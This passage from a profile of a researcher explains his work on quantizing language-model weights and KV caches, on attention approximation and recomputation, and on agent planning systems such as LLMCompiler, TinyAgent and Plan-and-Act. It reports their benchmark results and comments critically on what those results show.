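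The paper also warned that rising costs and the gap between compute and bandwidth "will soon make it very challenging to train larger models". Training became much more expensive but kept growing. In 2024 Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly 120 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Companies bought more chips and connected them with faster links. They also used much of the added compute to train on more text. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, only 2.3 times as many as GPT-3, so the trend the paper described of a 410-fold increase in model size every two years did not last.

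### SqueezeLLM: fewer bits for the weights

When a chip generates text for one user, it spends most of its time loading weights. Storing them in fewer bits should therefore help even if all the arithmetic stays in 16 bits. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *SqueezeLLM*, used this to drop a constraint of the HAWQ series, which spaced the stored values evenly to suit integer arithmetic. With 3 bits there are eight values to place, and SqueezeLLM chooses them to minimize

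Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))²

Q again marks the rounded value, and Fᵢᵢ is the average squared gradient for the weight wᵢ over 100 sample texts, used in place of the diagonal of the Hessian because it takes less computation. The stored values are placed closer to the more sensitive weights. For example, if weights of 0.10 and 0.20 have to share one value, the best choice is 0.15 when they matter equally but 0.11 when the first matters nine times as much.

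A few extreme weights also greatly widen the range to be covered. About 99.9% of the weights lie within a tenth of the full range, so spreading the eight values across all of it would waste most of them. SqueezeLLM can store the most extreme and most sensitive weights, 0.45% of the total, in a separate list at 16 bits each.

The table gives results for LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, with 3-bit weights. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Speed is relative to the 16-bit model on an A6000 GPU.

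| Method | Peak memory | Perplexity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 12.7 GB | 7.08 | 1× |
| Rounding to evenly spaced values | 2.9 GB | 28.26 | 2.3× |
| GPTQ | 2.9 GB | 9.55 | 2.3× |
| AWQ | 3.0 GB | 7.90 | 2.0× |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.9 GB | 7.75 | 2.1× |
| SqueezeLLM with 0.45% kept in 16 bits | 3.1 GB | 7.56 | 1.9× |

SqueezeLLM was more accurate than the other methods but no faster than simple rounding. Memory use fell more than fourfold while speed only about doubled, so loading weights did not take up all the running time. The paper overstates its result by calling the compression "lossless" down to 3 bits. The 7-billion-weight version of the chatbot Vicuna showed no visible loss at 4 bits, scoring 39.4% on the MMLU exam compared with 39.1% at 16 bits, but its score fell to 37.7% at 3 bits.

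These tests may also miss damage to long chains of reasoning. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) found that 4-bit weights were generally a good use of memory for science questions but a poor one for competition mathematics. On the mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion 8-bit weights beat one with 14 billion 4-bit weights, although the weights of each take up about the same space. The researchers quantized the models with GPTQ, and SqueezeLLM might have lost less accuracy.

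### KVQuant: fewer bits for the cache

In long conversations, the KV cache can outgrow the weights. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 counts keys and values. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 32 layers and 32 heads, with 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits, each token needs 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 0.5 MB. A context of 128K tokens would therefore need 64 GB, about five times as much as the weights, although the original model accepts only 4,096 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 GB for the same context because its heads share keys and values.

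Hooper and colleagues based KVQuant on how the numbers in the cache are distributed. In the keys, a few channels, or positions in the vector, have much larger numbers than the rest. If all the numbers for one token share a scale, these channels stretch it and the smaller numbers lose precision, so KVQuant gives each channel of the keys its own scale. It also rounds the keys before the model rotates them to encode their position in the text, because the rotation mixes pairs of channels.

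In LLaMA-7B, a simple 3-bit cache raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 10.87. Using separate scales for the key channels lowered it by 3.82, and rounding before the rotation lowered it by another 0.82. Unevenly spaced values, chosen much as in SqueezeLLM, lowered it by 0.29, and keeping the most extreme 1% of numbers in 16 bits lowered it by 0.19. Together, these changes brought perplexity down to 5.75, with a cache of 13.3 GB instead of 64 GB at 128K tokens. In a 4-bit version, the multiplications that use the cache ran 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as in 16 bits.

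The paper's title mentions 10 million tokens, the context that would fit in the memory of eight GPUs with a 2-bit cache. Tests of whether a model could use its context went only up to 32K tokens. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, the score fell from 56.4 to 53.7 with a 3-bit cache and to 36.5 with a 2-bit cache.

At 4 bits, some of KVQuant's complexity may be unnecessary. KIVI, a competing method, also uses separate scales for key channels, but it doesn't need unevenly spaced values or a separate list of extreme numbers. In *XQuant*, Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025) changed KIVI to round keys before the rotation and got a perplexity of 5.49 on Llama 2 7B, the same as KVQuant.

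*Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026), an independent study, supports the general approach. It tested reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering, using KIVI's version of the format that KVQuant also uses. For the same amount of memory, storing more tokens at 2 to 4 bits beat storing fewer tokens at 16 bits in 17 of 18 settings. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 65.4% with its full cache. At the tightest memory limit, it scored 5.8% with token deletion alone and about 41% with deletion and low precision combined.

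*KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2027), posted in August 2026 for a conference the following year, tested eight cache-compression methods on Qwen3-8B. Compression made the answer wrong in 12,520 (26%) of the 48,898 runs where the model had answered correctly without it. This total includes very aggressive compression settings. The only low-bit cache tested used HQQ, not KVQuant, so the result is more evidence of the risks of cache compression in general than of a problem with KVQuant.

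### Multipole Attention: reading less of the cache

Quantization makes the cache smaller, but the chip still reads all of it for every new token. *Multipole Attention for Efficient Long Context Reasoning* (2025), by Gholami and his co-authors, presents a method that reads only the most relevant part in full. Attention gives each earlier token a weight proportional to exp(q·k), where q is the new token's query vector and k is the earlier token's key vector, so tokens whose keys match the query poorly contribute little.

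The method groups similar keys into clusters, with about one cluster per 16 tokens, and stores each cluster's average key and average value. For each new token, it compares the query with the average keys and loads the best-matching clusters in full, up to a limit such as 512 tokens. It approximates the contribution of every other cluster, before the usual normalization, as

N · exp(q·k̄) · v̄

where N is the number of tokens in the cluster and k̄ and v̄ are its average key and value. This split between exact and grouped terms resembles the fast multipole method that Gholami used in Texas.

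On LongBench v2 questions with less than 32K tokens of text, Qwen3-8B scored 41.5% with full attention and 40.4% with a limit of 512 tokens. The group's earlier Squeezed Attention, which ignores the remaining clusters, scored 40.2%, so the approximation added almost nothing at that limit. It helped more with a limit of 128 tokens, raising the score from 36.3% to 38.1%. On synthetic arithmetic problems with 16K tokens of text, accuracy fell from 65% to 61% with the larger limit and to 40% with the smaller one.

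In the group's own tests, attention ran up to 4.5 times as fast on an A6000 with 16 texts at once, and up to 2.5 times as fast with one. These speedups are for attention alone. The method doesn't speed up prompt processing, and the full cache still has to fit in memory.

### XQuant: recomputing keys and values

A layer computes its keys and values by multiplying the same input, X, by two weight matrices. Tomar and colleagues therefore store only X, which takes half the space, and recompute the keys and values for each new token. On Llama 2 7B, a 4-bit X needed 13% of the memory of a 16-bit cache and raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.54. At 2 bits, KIVI needed about the same memory but had a perplexity of 6.42. X also changes little from one layer to the next, so a variant called XQuant-CL stores the differences between layers. With 3 bits, it cut memory tenfold and raised perplexity by 0.01.

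The advantage is smaller in models whose heads share keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, X has 4,096 numbers per token, while the key and value together have 2,048. Tomar and colleagues reduce X to 2,048 numbers by projecting it onto the directions that matter for the keys and values. At the same number of bits, this saves no memory over KIVI but is more accurate. With 2 bits, perplexity was 7.74, compared with 9.95 for KIVI and 6.24 without compression.

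Recomputation takes a lot of arithmetic. For each new token, a layer of Llama 2 7B needs 4ld² FLOPs, where l is the number of earlier tokens and d is the length of X. Tomar and colleagues calculated the effect on speed but did not measure it. They assumed an H100 with less memory bandwidth than the one Siavashi and colleagues used, which gives a break-even point of 378 FLOPs per byte. On that chip, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck after about 2,300 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 40,600 for Llama 3.1 8B. XQuant-CL needs eight times as much recomputation on Llama 3.1 8B, so by the same reasoning the limit drops to about 5,000 tokens.

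On current chips, XQuant may save memory but generate text more slowly at long contexts, where a smaller cache is most useful. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge this and designed XQuant for future hardware, expecting FLOPS to keep growing faster than memory bandwidth.

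## Language model agents and his present role

By late 2023 Gholami was also working on agents, which are language models that use tools such as search engines and calculators. Quantization reduces the computing resources needed for each run of a model, but an agent may run its model many times for one request. In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) aimed to reduce the number of runs and let tools work at the same time.

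### LLMCompiler: planning the tool calls first

They compared their method with ReAct, a widely used method from 2022. In ReAct, the model chooses one tool call, waits for the result, adds it to the prompt and reads the whole prompt again before choosing the next call. If a question needs eight searches, the model runs this loop eight times, even when no search depends on another.

LLMCompiler takes its idea from compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions and look for instructions that can run in parallel. Suppose a user asks whether Mount Kenya or Kilimanjaro is taller. A language model acting as the planner writes the whole list of tasks in one run:

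1. `search("height of Mount Kenya")`
2. `search("height of Kilimanjaro")`
3. `compare($1, $2)`

The placeholders `$1` and `$2` stand for the results of the first two tasks, so they show what the third task depends on. The tasks and their dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, in which links run one way and never loop back. Because the first two tasks contain no placeholders, the dispatcher releases both at once, and the executor runs the searches in parallel. The dispatcher is a simple queue and needs no language model. When the searches return 5,199 and 5,895 meters, the dispatcher puts these numbers into the third task and releases it. The model then writes the answer.

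If each model run and each search takes one second and the comparison takes almost no time, ReAct takes six seconds because it does four model runs and two searches one after another. LLMCompiler takes three seconds because it runs the model twice and does both searches at the same time. Two of the three seconds saved come from running the model less often. In practice, writing a full plan takes longer than writing a single call, so LLMCompiler starts releasing tasks while the planner is still writing.

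Kim and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions. The HotpotQA questions need two independent searches, and the Movie Recommendation questions need eight. The group wrote the third set, ParallelQA, which has 113 questions that combine searches with arithmetic.

| Questions | Model | ReAct accuracy | LLMCompiler accuracy | Speedup | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.5% | 62.0% | 1.8× | 3.4× |
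| Movie Recommendation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5% | 77.1% | 3.7× | 6.7× |
| ParallelQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 89.4% | 2.2× | 4.7× |
| HotpotQA | LLaMA-2 70B | 54.4% | 57.8% | 1.4× | n/a |
| Movie Recommendation | LLaMA-2 70B | 70.6% | 77.8% | 2.8× | n/a |
| ParallelQA | LLaMA-2 70B | 59.6% | 68.1% | 2.3× | n/a |

Costs fell mainly because the model no longer reprocessed a growing prompt. On Movie Recommendation, ReAct used about 20,000 input tokens per question and LLMCompiler used 2,800. The accuracy gains are less general and appear mostly where ReAct repeated a call or stopped before it had enough information. LLaMA-2 repeated calls on about a fifth of the ParallelQA questions, and its gain of almost nine points on that benchmark amounts to about ten questions.

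OpenAI released its own parallel function calling at about the same time, and it is a stronger baseline than ReAct. It was about as accurate as LLMCompiler on HotpotQA and Movie Recommendation, and it achieved at least 85% of LLMCompiler's time savings on all three sets. LLMCompiler had a clearer advantage in cost, which was roughly half of OpenAI's or less. It also worked with open models, unlike OpenAI's feature.

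When the next step depends on earlier results, LLMCompiler can send those results back to the planner to get a new graph. With this replanning, LLMCompiler ran 2.9 times as fast with GPT-4 as Tree-of-Thoughts, a step-by-step search method, on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. It solved about as many puzzles. On WebShop, a simulated online store, LLMCompiler took 26.7 seconds with GPT-4, compared with 19.9 for ReAct. But it succeeded on 55.6% of the shopping tasks, compared with 35.2% for ReAct, because it opened all the products a search returned before choosing one.

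The startup Narada says its product grew out of Berkeley research, and press reports link it to LLMCompiler.

### TinyAgent: the same planning on a laptop

LLaMA-2 70B is too large for most laptops, and using a bigger model in a data center means sending it private data. In *TinyAgent*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained small models that run on a MacBook to write LLMCompiler's plans. Their assistant, which Apple sponsored, has 16 functions for tasks such as sending email, creating calendar events and opening files.

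Small models were poor planners at first. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, wrote a correct plan for 12.7% of requests, and a model with 7 billion weights did so for 41.3%. They chose the wrong functions, invented names and got dependencies wrong. The group had GPT-4 Turbo write 80,000 training requests with matching plans, plus 2,000 for validation and testing, for about $500 in total. The training prompts also described functions that a request did not need, so the models learned to choose the relevant ones. After training, the success rate rose to 78.9% for the smaller model and 83.1% for the larger.

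Describing all 16 functions took a prompt of 2,762 tokens. A common way to shorten such a prompt is to include only the functions whose descriptions resemble the request, but this misses functions that the task needs and the request doesn't mention. For example, inviting someone to a meeting may require looking up their email address. The smaller model's success fell to 74.9% with this method. The group instead trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a request needs each function, and kept those above 50%. This left about four functions per request, halved the prompt and raised success to 80.1%.

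The last step was quantization to 4 bits.

| Model | Weight bits | Size | Time to plan | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | unknown | unknown | 3.9 s | 79.08% |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 16 | 2.2 GB | 3.9 s | 80.06% |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 4 | 0.68 GB | 2.9 s | 80.35% |
| TinyAgent-7B | 16 | 14.5 GB | 19.5 s | 84.95% |
| TinyAgent-7B | 4 | 4.37 GB | 13.1 s | 85.14% |

The slight rise in accuracy at 4 bits came from the additional training done with the rounding. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo favors TinyAgent, since GPT-4 Turbo wasn't trained on these 16 functions. With 1,000 test requests, the smaller model's lead of 1.3 points could also be chance, though the larger model's lead of six points is unlikely to be. GPT-4 Turbo also generated the test requests, and real users may ask for different things. A plan counted as correct if it had the right functions in the right order, which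 leaves out details such as the time of a meeting. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn a narrow planning task, but not that TinyAgent matches GPT-4 Turbo in general.

### Plan-and-Act: separate models for planning and clicking

A web agent can rarely plan everything in advance, because each click brings up a page it has not seen. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains two language models, a planner and an executor, to divide the work. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: open the list of contributors, then find the top one and follow that person. The executor reads the page's HTML and turns each step into clicks or typing. The planner writes a new plan after every action. Once the list is open, the new plan can include the contributor's name, so the plan also serves as the agent's memory.

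Few examples of such plans existed, so the group made its own. A language model wrote new requests, an agent tried to carry them out on the test websites, and another model discarded the failed attempts. A teacher model then worked backward from each successful run to a plan that could have produced it, and matched each step of the plan to the actions taken. This kept the plans close to how the sites work. GPT-4o used these examples to write 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans without visiting any site. It wrote another 5,000 modeled on training examples similar to the tasks the system had failed in validation.

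WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on websites that imitate real ones, including a forum and an online store. The table gives the success rate as the group improved the planner, first with an untrained executor and then with one trained on the benchmark's examples and 923 synthetic ones. The planner and executor both used the version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
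|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained on the benchmark's examples | 22.42% | 20.60% |
| Plus plans from synthetic runs | 24.24% | 30.30% |
| Plus 10,000 synthetic plans | 27.10% | 39.40% |
| Plus 5,000 targeted plans | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| Plus a new plan after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |
| Plus written reasoning in both roles | n/a | 57.58% |

Adding a weak planner cut the trained executor's success rate by more than 13 points, and training the planner on the benchmark's 1,113 examples lowered the rate further because the planner overfitted to them. A planner helped the trained executor only after training on the 10,000 extra plans. Replanning then added 10.3 points, the largest single gain after that stage, though writing a new plan after every action is slow. Reasoning added 3.6 points, or six tasks. The previous best system, WebRL, had scored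 49.1%.

On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, Plan-and-Act scored 81.36% with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and 58.08% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The higher score was a record for agents that read pages only as text. OpenAI had reported 87% in January 2025 for its Computer-Using Agent, which works from screenshots. Plan-and-Act's results date from March 2025 and came from models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to what web agents can do in late 2026.

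The two-model design remained in use with newer models. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it, mainly in games, with models such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. They asked the planner and the executor to describe the same situation separately. In 85% of the failed runs they analyzed, the two disagreed at least once about a fact that mattered, such as where a box stood. The executor ignored its instructions in only 31% of those runs.

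A disagreement during a long run may not have caused its failure, so the experiments provide stronger evidence. Giving a pair of GPT-5.6 models the true state of the game reduced disagreement from 61.9% to 7.3% of handoffs and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. However, correct facts would help each model even without better agreement. A version that only pointed out contradictions and let the two models discuss them still raised success on MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks, from 38.6% to 54.4%.

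The problem may be milder for Plan-and-Act itself, which reads text. With GPT-5.6-sol in both roles, disagreement occurred in 41.6% of handoffs with screenshots and 2.5% with a structured text description. But real HTML is much messier than such a description.

### Present post and work in 2026

The most recent primary evidence of Gholami's post is *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from January that also appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. It lists him at UC Berkeley as one of two equal advisers, alongside Chenfeng Xu. It doesn't give his job title, which UXL Foundation listed as research scientist in 2022. *Plan-and-Act* also listed him at ICSI in 2025. The 2026 paper omits that affiliation, but this alone doesn't show that he has left.

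The 2026 paper takes a different approach to the memory problem. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills in several tokens at a time, so it can do more arithmetic for each weight it loads. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which Gholami co-wrote, had compared the arithmetic intensity of diffusion models and ordinary ones. Diffusion models are still less accurate than ordinary ones, and Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to discarded computation. At each step the model predicts a token for every blank but keeps only the highest-confidence predictions. It resets the other positions to blanks and discards what it computed for them.

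Their method, Residual Context Diffusion, carries some of that information forward. For each position that is still blank, the input to the next step becomes

e = (1 − α)·m + α·Σⱼ pⱼEⱼ

Here m is the vector that represents a blank, pⱼ is the probability the model gave to token j, and Eⱼ is that token's vector. The weight α measures the model's uncertainty:

α = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the model is certain, α is 0. If it is torn equally between two tokens out of 128,000, α is about 0.06, and if every token is equally likely, α is 1. The most uncertain predictions therefore count most, which seems backward, since an average over the whole vocabulary says nothing about the missing word. Hu and colleagues defend the choice by citing evidence that uncertain tokens carry more of the useful information.

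Training is difficult because each step's input now depends on the previous step's output, and backpropagating through a long chain of steps takes too much memory. The group first trained a smaller model and froze it, then used its predictions in place of the previous step's output. Converting an existing diffusion model took about 300 million tokens of training. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points on benchmarks such as the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH500, and nearly doubled on the harder AIME problems. On AIME, the converted models matched the original models' best accuracy with as few as a fifth to a quarter of the steps. These comparisons are with the same diffusion models before conversion, so they don't show that diffusion has caught up with ordinary language models.

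### Statements on risk

Two of the agent papers comment briefly on the effects of AI. In the 2024 conference version of the LLMCompiler paper, Kim and colleagues wrote that they did not find any of its potential societal consequences "particularly noteworthy". *TinyAgent*, from September 2024, says in its ethics statement that people should be able to review and override an agent's decisions throughout a task, because language models still make things up. It also warns that synthetic training data can carry regional and cultural biases. Gholami co-wrote both papers with several others, so neither is good evidence of his personal views on AI risk or policy.
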